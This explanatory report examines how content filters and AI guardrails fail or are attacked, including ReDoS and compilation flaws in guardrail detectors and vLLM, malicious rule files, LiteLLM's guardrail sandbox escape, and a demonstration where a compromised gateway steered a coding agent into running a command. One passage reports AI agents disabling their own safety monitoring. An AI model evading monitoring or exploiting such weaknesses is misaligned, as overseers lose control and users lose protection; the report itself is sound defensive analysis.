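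The main reason for the speed was that attackers are also fast. When researchers disclose a vulnerability, someone often publishes code that demonstrates it, and a new firewall rule can protect a website until its owner installs the proper fix. In May 2019, for example, Cloudflare had quickly released a rule against a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint and soon saw a surge of attempts to exploit it. The pressure to release rules quickly has since grown. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports that, of the exploited vulnerabilities CrowdStrike observed that had public demonstration code, 91% were exploited within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes.

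These figures support releasing urgent rules within minutes or hours, but they don't justify sending every change everywhere within seconds. None of the four faulty changes was that urgent. The 2019 rule was a minor change on trial, and CrowdStrike's rules were meant to routinely collect information about possible new attack techniques. The November file was one of hundreds that Cloudflare generated each day. The December emergency was real, but Cloudflare was releasing the protection gradually and could have turned off the unneeded test tool the same way. The company conceded in its plan that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary."

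Another reason was that the companies did not think of rules as code. CrowdStrike emphasizes that its Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code or a kernel driver. That is accurate, but the data determines which parts of the code run. A new rule can make the program take a code path that no test has covered, as happened with field 21. Keeping rules in a data file lets a company update them without releasing new software, but it still needs to test the rules and the software together.

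### Treating the filter's own files like strangers' input

After the November outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check the configuration files it generates as strictly as it checks user input. Programmers expect user input to be malformed, and sometimes malicious, so they write code to reject anything unsuitable, but they tend to trust files from their own company. The proxy did check the number of features in November, but the code had no sensible way to continue when the check failed. According to the 2025 plan, the proxy should have switched to validated default values, which at worst would have made bot detection less precise.

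Cloudflare, in its account of the finished work, attributes both 2025 outages to code that assumed its input would always be valid. The company has since written its engineering standards as short rules, and AI reviewers now flag code that may break them. One rule bans the Rust command that turned the oversized file into a crash, except in tests and build scripts. Cloudflare says that earlier enforcement would have stopped both bugs before they reached its network. This claim is more convincing for the November outage, because the dangerous command is easy to search for, than for the December outage, because programmers had overlooked that bug for years.

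CrowdStrike made similar repairs at several points. By July 25 the sensor checked the length of the list before reading from it, and from July 27 its build tools compared the number of fields in each template with the number of values supplied. CrowdStrike also corrected the validator and began testing every new rule in the part of the sensor that would interpret it. The length check is the most important repair because it works even if all the others miss a mistake.

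### Releasing rules in stages

Even improved checks find only the mistakes that someone anticipated. In a staged release, the company first sends a change to a small part of the network and continues only if everything looks normal, so an unforeseen mistake affects a few users instead of all of them.

CrowdStrike began releasing its rules in stages after the 2024 accident. A new rule now goes first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with a pause after each step to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where they receive new rules.

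After its 2019 outage, Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, while keeping a faster route for emergencies. In December 2025 it admitted that it had not yet extended the staged releases it used for software to configuration changes. It had begun that work after an outage in November but had not finished when another occurred in December. The company believed the change would have helped.

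Cloudflare announced on May 1, 2026, that the work was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026). Its new system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors network health and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. It can handle a data file like the one in November or a switch like the one in December. Cloudflare says that if the November file went out again, the system would detect the failure after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic.

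The company also set up backup ways to log in to 18 important services, because engineers being locked out of their own tools had slowed its response in 2019 and in both 2025 outages. In April 2026 it held a practice drill with more than 200 staff.

An accident during this work shows the risks of such a program and the value of gradual change. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automated task meant to replace a risky manual process for removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to announce. Because of an error in its request, the task received a list of all customers' blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and began deleting them. The accident involved address routing rather than a filter rule, but the underlying mistake was familiar, since one program misinterpreted what another had sent it.

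The task worked through the list gradually, so engineers could stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or roughly 25%. The last of these were not restored until about five hours after the first withdrawals. Cloudflare had been building a system for faster recovery, but it was not ready. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, regards such timing as unavoidable because a risk that a company knows about and is working on remains until the fix is in place.

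Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some apparently still do. Engineers need a fast way to deploy rules in an emergency if a new attack can begin within 35 minutes, but a rule written in a hurry is more likely to contain a mistake.

Staged release also depends on the fault appearing early. All four accidents were obvious within minutes because ordinary traffic or computer activity triggered them, so a small trial would very probably have exposed them. But a pattern that is slow only on rare, carefully chosen text could pass every stage unnoticed, then fail everywhere when an attacker sends that text.

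## What goes wrong when outsiders can supply the pattern?

The faulty rules at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike came from the companies' own staff, but many filters also accept patterns from customers, moderators or other programs. An attacker can supply a pattern that is very slow to match, or can attack the filter earlier, while it compiles the pattern.

### Why filters accept patterns from outside

The maker of a filter can't know everything its users need to block. No general rule set covers the format of a hospital's patient numbers or a company's secret project names, but a short pattern can describe it. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* explains how users can add such patterns to NeMo Guardrails, a library of filters for language models. It suggests using them to block keywords, detect sensitive data such as Social Security numbers, and filter profanity. The library can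 apply the patterns to users' messages, the model's answers, and passages the application retrieves for the model.

Nightfall, a data-protection company, uses machine learning for its standard detectors but lets customers add their own patterns. Moderators of discussion sites also use patterns, for example to catch a banned word in several spellings. This lets them react to a wave of spam within minutes without waiting for a programmer.

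### Why a pattern is harder to accept than a text

A filter's owner can analyze their own patterns in advance and replace the slow ones, but has to do this automatically for each new pattern that an outsider supplies. The surveys of published packages showed that detectors both flag safe patterns and miss slow ones. Wrongly rejecting a pattern leaves a customer without a rule they need, while wrongly accepting one can stop the service.

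Limits on the length of the text also become less useful, because an attacker who chooses the pattern can pick one whose matching time grows exponentially with the length of the text. A few dozen characters are then enough to stall the filter, and hardly any filter can refuse texts that short.

A linear-time engine prevents exponential matching time, but its matching time is linear in the length of the text only for a fixed pattern. The time also grows with the size of the pattern, and the attacker now controls both the pattern and the text. A pattern of 10,000 symbols and a text of a million characters could require on the order of ten billion steps.

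A customer who means no harm can stall a shared filter by copying a popular but slow pattern for email addresses from a programming site and supplying it to the filter.

### A guardrail that ran its callers' patterns

The flaw CVE-2026-15154 affected a guardrail in OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running AI models. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails*, a program called the orchestrator sends a model's inputs and outputs to separate programs, called detectors, for checking. One built-in detector, from the open-source project guardrails-detectors, can look for credit card numbers, email addresses and similar data.

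Each request to this detector contains the texts to check and a list of the checks to run. The caller can put a pattern in the list instead of naming a standard check. This was a documented feature, so an attacker didn't need to trick the detector into accepting a pattern.

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026), the detector compared each entry in the list with the names of its standard checks. If an entry matched none of them, the detector treated it as a pattern and passed it straight to Python's standard matcher, a backtracking engine with no time limit. The detector added no time limit of its own and did not restrict the pattern's complexity or the length of the pattern or the text.

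A caller could therefore send an exponential pattern and a short text that would take practically forever to reject. The request would occupy one worker process (a copy of the program that handles requests) and use all the processor time available to it. The detector started with four workers, so four such requests were enough to disable it. The delay described in Red Hat's report arose during matching, after the pattern had compiled normally, although the report mentions a lack of "compilation safeguards."

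Red Hat found the flaw in an internal security audit it calls Project Glasswing (Mythos), a name that suggests the auditors used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The software project's developers had introduced the vulnerable code when they rewrote the built-in detectors in Python. No numbered release included the code, but Red Hat's customers received it because Red Hat built its product directly from the project's development branch.

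According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-15154* (2026), Red Hat's security team received the report on June 26, 2026, and the flaw became public on July 8. An early copy of the record, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* (2026), lists the fix as deferred. Red Hat later released fixes for versions 2.25, 3.3 and 3.4 of the platform. Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:53263* announced the 3.3 fix, version 3.3.6, on August 11.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw, but it made that assessment within hours of publication. The assessment therefore does not show whether anyone exploited the flaw in the weeks before customers could install the fix. Red Hat now describes this guardrail system as legacy and recommends NeMo Guardrails instead.

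### Why the score doesn't count the bypass

Red Hat gave the flaw a severity score of 6.5, assuming that an attacker must already be on an adjacent network, such as the same local network. The score would have been 7.5 if an attacker could reach the detector from anywhere. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* explains that end users don't interact directly with the vulnerable interface. One of the project's maintainers confirmed that requests normally go through the orchestrator or another proxy.

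That assumption is reasonable for a normal installation, but it doesn't cover every supported one. Red Hat's documentation also describes running the built-in detector without the orchestrator, and authentication is an optional setting. An operator who made the detector reachable from outside without authentication would face the more serious version of the flaw.

A proxy also helps only if it doesn't forward patterns from its own callers. Red Hat's system includes an optional gateway in which the operator chooses combinations of checks in advance and gives each combination its own web address. An application can then choose a combination without supplying a pattern.

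Red Hat warns that the attack could stop the guarded pipeline or lead to "a bypass of guardrail protections," but the score lists a high impact on availability and none on secrecy or correctness. They differ because the effect of the detector's failure depends on how the operator configured the orchestrator. Users can't reach the model if the orchestrator fails closed, but can use it without the filter if it fails open.

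In both cases the detector becomes unavailable, and the score covers only that direct effect. The flaw is more serious than 6.5 suggests for an operator whose orchestrator fails open. Changing the impact on correctness from "none" to "low" would raise the score to 7.1, and "high" would raise it to 8.1.

A second flaw in the same component was worse because it involved a more powerful rule language. An ordinary pattern can waste time and memory but can't open a file. The detector also let callers supply an XML schema, which specifies how a document in the XML data format must be organized and can refer to other schemas stored elsewhere. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15143* (2026), the detector followed these references without restriction, so a caller could make it read local files or contact internal services, possibly exposing passwords or other credentials.

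Red Hat gave the schema flaw a draft score of 9.3, partly because it assumed that an attacker could reach the detector over any network. For the pattern flaw, it assumed that the attacker needed access to an adjacent network. It is hard to see why the two should differ, since schemas and patterns arrive through the same interface. Using the same assumption for both would have raised the pattern flaw's score or lowered the schema flaw's.

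### What the attacker could already do

A slow pattern is a much smaller problem if only people with extensive access can supply it. Giskard, an open-source framework for testing AI models, had almost the same programming mistake as guardrails-detectors. One of its checks, which tests whether a text matches a given pattern, passed the pattern to Python's matcher without a time limit. But developers write these checks themselves and run them on their own machines.

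According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2489* (2026), an attacker needs write access to a check to exploit this flaw, CVE-2026-40319, and someone must then run the tests. A person who can edit a project's test code can usually do worse than make the tests hang. The most plausible harm is to automated build systems, where a test that never finishes can hold up other work. Giskard's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.2b1.

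The record gives a score of 5.5 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 1.0 under version 4.0. The scores differ mostly because the higher one is based on an attacker who needs no privileges and can cause a serious loss of availability, while the lower one is based on an attacker who needs some privileges and can cause a small loss. The lower score better fits a local testing tool.

Kibana, a web interface for searching and charting data, is a less clear case. Its optional AI assistant can send some of that data to an outside language model. An anonymization step hides sensitive values first, and customers can add patterns of their own to it. Elastic's *Kibana 8.19.11, 9.2.5 Security Update (ESA-2026-14)* discloses a flaw, CVE-2026-26936, that could make this step take exponential time.

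Elastic, which makes Kibana, scored the flaw at 4.9, assuming the attacker has high privileges. Tenable's *CVE-2026-26936* (2026) gives a score of 7.5, which assumes the attacker needs no privileges. Elastic's score fits an administrator who deliberately writes a slow rule. The higher score could fit an outsider who gets text that is slow to process into the data after an administrator has unknowingly written a vulnerable rule. Elastic's notice gives too little detail to tell whether an outsider could do this.

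For customers who can't upgrade, Elastic recommends turning off all custom anonymization rules. This prevents the slowdown, but the assistant could then send the outside model the values those rules were meant to hide, so customers who follow the advice may need to turn off the assistant as well.

A discussion site trusts its moderators to remove other people's posts but usually not to administer its servers. If the filter runs moderators' patterns without limits, any moderator can stop it, deliberately or by mistake, and so can anyone who steals a moderator's password.

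### How compilation can fail before any text arrives

The flaws in Red Hat's detector, Giskard and Kibana all arise during matching. The regex engine compiles the pattern before matching begins, so protections that depend on the text don't cover compilation.

*Class RegexGuard* documents one such protection in Groovy, a programming language that uses Java's matcher. The matcher has no built-in time limit, so the guard wraps the text in code that checks a deadline as the matcher reads characters. A runaway match keeps rereading the same characters, so a check stops it soon after the deadline passes. The deadline has no effect during compilation, when the engine reads the pattern instead of the text.

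**Deep nesting** can exhaust the stack, the part of memory where a program keeps track of unfinished procedure calls. A compiler often handles a group in parentheses by calling the same procedure again for the group's contents. Each further level of nesting adds another unfinished call, which takes up more space on the stack.

Go's standard regular expression engine matches in linear time, but an outsider who supplied the pattern could still crash a program that used it. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2022) explains that an extremely deeply nested pattern could exhaust the stack and force the whole program to exit (CVE-2022-24921). The linear-time guarantee did not prevent this, because the program exited before matching began.

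Such a pattern had to be about 2 megabytes long, far longer than anyone would normally write, so a service that limited patterns to a few thousand characters would have been safe. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-24921* (2022) gives the flaw a score of 7.5, which is fair for a service that accepts patterns of any size but too high for one with a reasonable limit. Go's developers fixed it in versions 1.16.15 and 1.17.8.

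Counted repetition can exhaust memory with a much shorter pattern. A number in braces sets how many times the item before it repeats, so `a{10}` matches ten a's. A simple automaton has no counter, so regex compilers commonly make ten copies of the item. Nested counts multiply, so `(a{10}){10}` requires 100 copies.

Each further level adds six characters to the written pattern and multiplies the number of copies by ten. With *d* levels there are 10^*d* copies, so the compiled form grows exponentially while the written pattern grows only in proportion to *d*. Limiting the length of the pattern isn't enough. The compiler also has to limit the counts or the size of the compiled form, and stop before it runs out of memory. Linear-time engines need this protection too if they compile counts by copying.

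A deterministic automaton, which is in only one state at a time, can grow exponentially even without nested counts. Suppose a pattern accepts any text of a's and b's whose tenth letter from the end is an a. Because the text could end at any point, the automaton must always track which of the last ten letters were a's, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 states. If the pattern tests the thirtieth letter from the end instead, the automaton needs over a billion.

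For the same pattern, the list in Thompson's method would have at most 31 entries. Some programs build deterministic states only when the text requires them, which avoids a long compilation delay, but they still need a memory limit.

### Patterns that control the form of a model's answer

Three flaws in vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, show how compiling a pattern can fail. A caller can ask vLLM for structured output, where the model's answer must fit a given pattern, such as a standard date format. This controls the form of the answer without judging whether the content is harmful, so it is not a safety filter. But the server still has to compile a stranger's pattern, as many filters do.

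| Flaw | What the caller's pattern did | Severity score | Fixed in vLLM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-48943 | An invalid pattern crashed the server | 6.5 | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-55574 | A valid pattern took too long to compile | 8.7 | 0.24.0 |
| CVE-2026-73556 | The same, in another compiler | 5.3 | 0.26.0 |

The oldest and simplest flaw was in how vLLM handled invalid patterns. When a pattern is invalid, for instance because a parenthesis is missing, the compiler reports an error. vLLM should have caught this error and rejected the request, but it did not, so the server crashed. OSV's *GHSA-9hcf-v7m4-6m2j* (2025) classifies the flaw as an uncaught exception.

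MITRE's *CVE-2025-48943* (2025) labels the same flaw ReDoS, although no slow matching was involved. The label matters because a faster matcher or a time limit would not have prevented this crash, but a few lines of error-handling code would have. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48942* reports that an invalid JSON schema (a description of the required structure of JSON data) could also crash the vLLM server.

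In *CVE-2025-48943*, Red Hat rates the crash as moderate because it affected only the application and left the operating system stable. People using the model would still have lost service until vLLM restarted. Red Hat had no workaround to recommend.

The two flaws from 2026 involved valid patterns. vLLM can use several compilers for structured output, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) explains that two of them, xgrammar and outlines, had no time limit. With outlines, vLLM did check patterns first and rejected backreferences and some other features. But the check did not estimate the size of the compiled form, so a pattern with nested repetitions could pass and then make the number of states grow exponentially.

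The developers repaired those two compilers but overlooked a third, lm-format-enforcer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73556* (2026), published about five weeks after the first record, calls the new flaw a "missed sibling." By then vLLM had a function for compiling patterns with a time limit, but the code for the third compiler didn't use it. A single request, sent without logging in, could therefore occupy a processor core and stall structured output.

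These two flaws cause nearly identical failures but have scores of 8.7 and 5.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) uses version 4.0 of the scoring system and rates the loss of availability as high, while the later record uses version 3.1 and rates it as low. An operator who sorted repairs by score might fix one compiler promptly and leave the other for months.

An invalid pattern is harder to handle in a filter than in structured output. For structured output, vLLM can return an error to the caller, who wrote the pattern and can correct it. In a filter, the person whose message is waiting to be checked often didn't write the pattern.

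ByteChef, a tool for building automated workflows, lets a workflow's creator add patterns to its guardrails. It checks each pattern's length and syntax before use and limits how many characters the matcher may read during a match. If a pattern is invalid, ByteChef blocks the request rather than silently letting it past a check that doesn't work. A typing mistake in one pattern can therefore block users who did nothing wrong until the creator corrects it.

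## How can a filter's configuration be turned against it?

In configuration injection, an attacker gets content of their choice into a filter's rules or settings. This can happen in three ways. The filter's owner may load a rule file that someone else wrote, without realizing that the file can run code. The filter may have an interface that accepts code as a rule, which is dangerous if the wrong person can reach it or the code can do too much. Or the filter may create rules from the data it inspects, so that a stranger can influence them by sending a request.

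### Spam rules that run commands

Apache SpamAssassin is an open-source spam filter that keeps its rules in `.cf` text files. A typical rule pairs a pattern to look for in a message with a score. The filter adds up the scores of the rules that match and treats the message as spam if the total is high enough. Administrators can write their own rule files or install other people's.

Between December 2019 and March 2021, the project announced four flaws that let a malicious rule file run commands on the filter's machine:

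| Flaw | Announced | Fixed in version | Signs of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-11805 | December 2019 | 3.4.3 | No output or errors |
| CVE-2020-1930 | January 2020 | 3.4.4 | Not stated |
| CVE-2020-1931 | January 2020 | 3.4.4 | Warnings |
| CVE-2020-1946 | March 2021 | 3.4.5 | No output or errors |

McGrail (2019) warned in *Apache SpamAssassin v3.4.3 released with fix for CVE-2018-11805* that the commands could run without producing any output or errors, and Markowitz (2021) repeated the warning in *CVE-2020-1946*. An administrator testing such a file might therefore see nothing wrong. Attempts to exploit the flaw that McGrail (2020) announced in *[CVE-2020-1931] Apache SpamAssassin Nefarious rule configuration (.cf) files* were less stealthy because they caused warnings.

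The developers needed three releases to fix these flaws, probably in part because the rule language can do so much. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, a rule can contain a Perl pattern, call one of the filter's own test functions or do arithmetic on the results of other rules. The filter has to turn these rules into something it can run, and a mistake in handling any of these features could let a rule do more than the filter's designers intended.

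### How an attacker's rule file gets installed

An attacker can exploit these flaws only by getting a malicious rule file onto the machine, not by sending an email. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-1930* explains that SpamAssassin keeps its rule files in two system directories and a directory in each user's home. Only an administrator or someone with an account on the machine can put a file there, so an outsider would have to persuade one of them to install it.

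Red Hat gave CVE-2020-1930 a severity score of 6.7, while the US government's database, NVD, gave it 8.1 on the assumption that an attacker could exploit it over a network without any privileges. In *CVE-2020-1946*, NVD also assumed that the attack is easy, which produced a score of 9.8. That is too high for a typical installation. But an attacker doesn't have to break in if administrators download rule files from strangers, which is why all four announcements included advice to get rules only from trusted places.

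The first sentence of CVE-2020-1930's public description describes the flaw as affecting versions before 3.4.3, but the fix came in 3.4.4. An administrator running 3.4.3 who read only that sentence might not have upgraded.

Malicious rules could still do harm after the flaws were fixed. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-1946* warns that they could seriously disrupt email even if they couldn't run commands. For example, a filter working as designed would apply a rule that gave every message a high score, or one that gave a particular spammer's messages a negative score.

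SpamAssassin's updater can check an update's digital signature before installing it, according to the Apache SpamAssassin manual for *sa-update*. A valid signature shows that the holder of a trusted key approved the file, but not that the rules are harmless. The updater also has an option, marked "DANGEROUS" in the manual, that lets updates load plugin code.

SpamAssassin has an option that lets ordinary users on a shared mail server write their own rules. The manual text quoted by cPanel, a maker of web server management software, says the option is off by default because it could be a "severe security hole." SpamAssassin often runs as a daemon, a background program that serves every user. If the daemon runs as root, the account with unrestricted rights, a user's rule might give that user root access. The option can also slow the server without an attack, because the filter has to recompile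 all its tests for each message to a user who has written a rule.

Even with this option on, some settings are too sensitive for users to change through the daemon. A user's own settings file can't override those that the manual classes as administrator settings. Users who run SpamAssassin directly can change all of them, which is less dangerous because the program then normally has only that user's rights.

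### A guardrail file that runs Python

Guardrails, a Python framework from Guardrails AI, checks what language models produce. A developer can describe the checks in an XML file that names each check and gives its arguments, such as a maximum length. HiddenLayer's *Guardrails Vulnerability Report* (2024) explains that the framework treated some of these arguments as Python expressions and passed them to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. Loading the file therefore ran any Python its author had put in those arguments.

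HiddenLayer, an AI security company, suggested that a victim might find such a file recommended on a forum or in a public code repository. Developers who would never run a stranger's program might still load an XML file from one, because it looks like a list of settings. The severity score of 7.8 reflects that a victim must load the file.

The Guardrails developers had deliberately let arguments be Python expressions, whereas SpamAssassin's developers had not meant rule files to run commands. This gave Guardrails rule writers far more power than most checks need, since a program can read a number or a list of words from a file without executing anything.

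OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024) lists the affected versions as 0.2.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.10, which contains the fix. HiddenLayer's report gives 0.5.0 as the last affected version, but OSV's range is safer to rely on because it includes nine later versions. HiddenLayer first contacted the project's administrators on July 8, 2024. On September 6, the project was still asking how to handle the report, and it released the fix on September 17.

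### Guardrails written as programs

LiteLLM's custom guardrails are designed to run code. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single way to reach more than 100 language model providers. It also stores the providers' access keys, enforces budgets and applies guardrails. An administrator can write a custom guardrail as a Python function that inspects each request or answer and decides whether to allow, block or change it. Typical uses are removing personal data and blocking passwords pasted into prompts.

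LiteLLM also has an endpoint, a web address that programs can call, for testing a guardrail on sample text before deploying it. The endpoint ran the submitted code in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate the code from the rest of the server. According to X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM*, the sandbox used pattern matching to reject code that contained dangerous names.

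The sandbox was itself a pattern-based filter. A general programming language offers many ways to do the same thing, and a list of forbidden names can't cover them all. X41 D-Sec, a German security company, showed that submitted code could escape the sandbox and run commands on the server (CVE-2026-40217). In the default Docker image, the ready-made package that many operators install, LiteLLM ran as root, so the escaped code also had root privileges.

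The developers replaced the sandbox with RestrictedPython, an existing tool that permits only a limited part of Python. The maintainers' advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), lists 1.83.11 as the fixed version, but its list of affected versions ends at 1.83.9. The copy in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) links to 1.83.10 as the patched release, so 1.83.10 and 1.83.11 both appear to contain the fix.

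### Who could reach the test endpoint?

The maintainers say that in default configurations a caller needs a proxy administrator's credential to use the endpoint. That would make the flaw less serious, since administrators already control the gateway. X41 D-Sec's advisory is inconsistent about the access required. Its summary describes the attacker as an authenticated user, and its severity score of 8.7 is based on low privileges, but its advice to operators describes the endpoint as requiring the master key, the gateway's main administrator credential.

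Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains why the restriction did not hold in practice. Before version 1.82.0, an ordinary user could exploit a separate flaw in LiteLLM's permissions to reach administrator endpoints, including those that ran guardrail code. Version 1.82.0 added an administrator check to the guardrail endpoints themselves, but another flaw let users make themselves administrators, and the full set of fixes was not available until version 1.83.14. Obsidian gave the combination of flaws a score of 9.9.

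The maintainers' statement therefore accurately describes how LiteLLM was supposed to work, but operators running older versions could not rely on it. Obsidian attributes the failure to an assumption repeated throughout the code that an earlier step had already checked the caller. It recommends that an endpoint that installs guardrail code verify the caller's authority itself, even if another part of the program has already done so.

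The escape also gave an attacker more power than an administrator's credential, which only let its holder manage the gateway. It exposed the server underneath, including the providers' keys in their original form and possibly passwords for databases and cloud services. An attacker could use those keys elsewhere, bypassing the gateway's budgets and logs.

An attacker who controls the gateway also controls what an agent reads. In Obsidian's demonstration, a coding agent reached its language model through a compromised gateway. The gateway altered the model's answer to make the agent run a command, and also altered the safety check on that command. The agent's guard model could not stop the attack because it depended on the same gateway.

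### What attackers tried

The repair took more than two months, and attackers began looking for vulnerable servers before a stable release containing the new sandbox was available:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| February 13 | X41 D-Sec finds the flaw |
| February 24 | Developers add administrator checks but keep the weak sandbox |
| April 8 | X41 D-Sec publishes its advisory, with no patch available |
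| April 15 | Developers adopt the new sandbox in the source code, and the first suspicious requests reach decoy servers |
| April 22 | The stable release of version 1.83.10 comes out |
| April 25 | Version 1.83.14 completes the repair of the related flaws |

X41 D-Sec published without a patch because the mailing list it had used to coordinate the disclosure limits how long a vulnerability can stay secret, and that time had run out. Until the patch was released, operators could protect themselves by blocking the test endpoint at a server in front of LiteLLM, as both X41 D-Sec and the maintainers advised.

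The decoy servers belonged to the security company Zenity. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the test endpoint between April 15 and May 24. Of these, 520 arrived on the first day and were identical. Each contained a harmless guardrail that only returned a marker, from which the sender could learn whether the key was valid and whether the server ran submitted code.

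At most 49 requests could have been attempts to do more. In some of those from May, the sender tried to read the server's secrets or run commands. A few were so crude that the old sandbox would have stopped them, but Zenity replayed others on a vulnerable version in its lab and confirmed that they worked.

The requests used 47 different guessed keys, many of them defaults or obvious choices. Requiring an administrator's credential doesn't protect a server that still uses the example master key from LiteLLM's documentation, because anyone who has read the documentation can use that key to become an administrator.

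Zenity's evidence shows that attackers knew about the flaw and had working methods, but because it comes from decoys, it doesn't show how many real servers were vulnerable or whether anyone broke into one.

### The checks that production lacked

The test endpoint had a sandbox that searched for dangerous names. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), the endpoints that created and updated production guardrails did not apply the same checks. An administrator who saw the test endpoint reject some code could therefore have wrongly assumed that production would reject it too.

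Obsidian had found what appears to be the same weakness while investigating the permission flaws, but did not request a separate CVE number. The developers merged a fix in February 2026 and included it in version 1.82.0. The entry for CVE-2026-59821 did not appear until July 8, so operators who followed only the vulnerability catalogue would not have seen the weakness listed separately until more than four months after the fix was merged.

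The severity scores for this flaw are even harder to use than usual. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) lists 2.1 under version 4.0 of the scoring system and 7.2 under version 3, while GitLab gives 4.7. GitLab scored the flaw as doing little harm to secrecy, correctness or availability, which is difficult to reconcile with its own description of an attacker running any code and reading the server's secrets. The score of 7.2 fits that description better.

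Even a severity score of 7.2 is too low for some servers, because that score is for an attacker who already has high privileges. According to GitLab, LiteLLM could treat callers as administrators if the operator had not set a master key. The same formula gives 9.8 for such a server if strangers can reach it.

### Log entries that become blocking rules

Fail2ban protects servers by reading other programs' logs. When an address causes too many suspicious entries, such as failed logins, Fail2ban adds a firewall rule that blocks it. The administrator chooses the patterns used to identify suspicious entries, but the addresses in the rules come from the logs.

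Logs also contain text from strangers. A web server may record part of a request in an error message, along with the sender's address. A pattern for reading the log has to distinguish that address from any address the sender wrote in the request. If it matches the wrong one, the sender can choose which address Fail2ban blocks.

INCIBE's *CVE-2013-2178* (2013) describes this kind of flaw in four of Fail2ban's configuration files for the Apache web server. Before version 0.8.10, these files did not properly validate log messages, so an outsider could get arbitrary addresses blocked by putting certain text in a request. The flaw became public on June 8, 2013, according to GCVE (2013), and Debian's *CVE-2013-2178* lists the package as fixed in all current releases of that Linux distribution.

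The attack resembles one Ptacek and Newsham described in 1998, where forged packets make an intrusion detector cut off an innocent machine. But here the attacker doesn't have to forge packets, because the false sender address is only text in an otherwise ordinary request. The blocked party could be an innocent customer, a business partner or the administrator.

An attacker gains much less from this flaw than from the flaws in LiteLLM. They can't use it to run code, and they can add blocks but can't exempt themselves from inspection. But the flaw requires much less access, since anyone who can send a request to the web server can try it. The medium score of 5.0 is reasonable for a typical website, though the harm depends on whose address the attacker chooses.

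Stricter patterns fix this kind of flaw by accepting an address only from the part of the log entry that the server controls. Restricting who may edit Fail2ban's configuration would not help, because the attacker never edits it.

### Who may write rules, and with what rights does the filter run?

If a filter's rules can run code, permission to write a rule should be as hard to get as permission to run a program on the server. Obsidian recommends treating LiteLLM administrators as people with access to the whole machine. Even after the sandbox repair, an administrator can register outside tools that the gateway starts as programs on its own server, which Obsidian calls a trade-off rather than a bug. The new sandbox blocks one way of reaching the server, but someone with a stolen administrator credential can still reach it by registering a tool.

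Regular reviews of the rules can miss some of an intruder's changes. LiteLLM can load callbacks, pieces of code that run on every request, from its configuration file. Callbacks loaded this way never appear in the administrators' web interface, so Obsidian advises operators to check the file and the installed code as well.

Trusting a configuration's author isn't enough, since Cloudflare's and CrowdStrike's faulty updates came from their own staff. AI agents can also weaken safeguards they have permission to change. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out other tasks.

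The filter's privileges limit the damage a malicious rule can do. McGrail (2020), in *[CVE-2020-1930] Apache SpamAssassin Nefarious rule configuration (.cf) files*, advised administrators who could not upgrade against running the daemon with elevated privileges or using other people's rules. X41 D-Sec and Zenity gave similar advice about LiteLLM, which already had a non-root version of its Docker image.

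Running a filter under an ordinary account protects other parts of the machine, but not the secrets the filter itself needs. LiteLLM has to read the providers' keys to forward requests, so code that escapes into the same process can read them too, whichever account it runs under. Running custom rules in a separate process without access to those keys would protect the keys better, though the rules would still have access to any private text they must inspect.

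## Can filters built on language models be made unavailable too?

Attackers can make guard models unavailable in two ways, even if the software around them has none of the flaws described in the previous sections. Some texts make a guard model write an extremely long analysis before it gives a verdict. Others make it block harmless requests.

### What a check costs

A language model can read many input tokens (words or parts of words) at once, but it writes its output one token at a time. A guard model that writes out an analysis therefore takes longer the more it writes.

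*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time different filters added to safe tasks in a simulated physical environment. A filter made only of rules added almost no time. Filters that called one fine-tuned model per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, and designs that used a language model more heavily added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard model to check each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, each check took 0.6 seconds and produced about 196 tokens. The average task needed 4.22 checks, which took 2.5 seconds in total, or about 7% of the task's time. If an attacker made every check take 50 times as long, a task that normally takes about 35 seconds would take more than two and a half minutes.

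### How one slow check delays the others

Several agents may share one guard model, so a slow check for one agent can delay checks for the others. Suppose the guard handles one check at a time, each check takes 0.6 seconds, and a new one arrives every second. The guard is idle 40% of the time, and no check waits.

Now suppose one check takes 30 seconds. The next check arrives a second after it and waits 29 seconds. Once the slow check ends, the guard finishes a check every 0.6 seconds while new ones still arrive every second, so each check waits 0.4 seconds less than the one before. By the time the queue clears, 73 checks have waited a combined total of almost 18 minutes.

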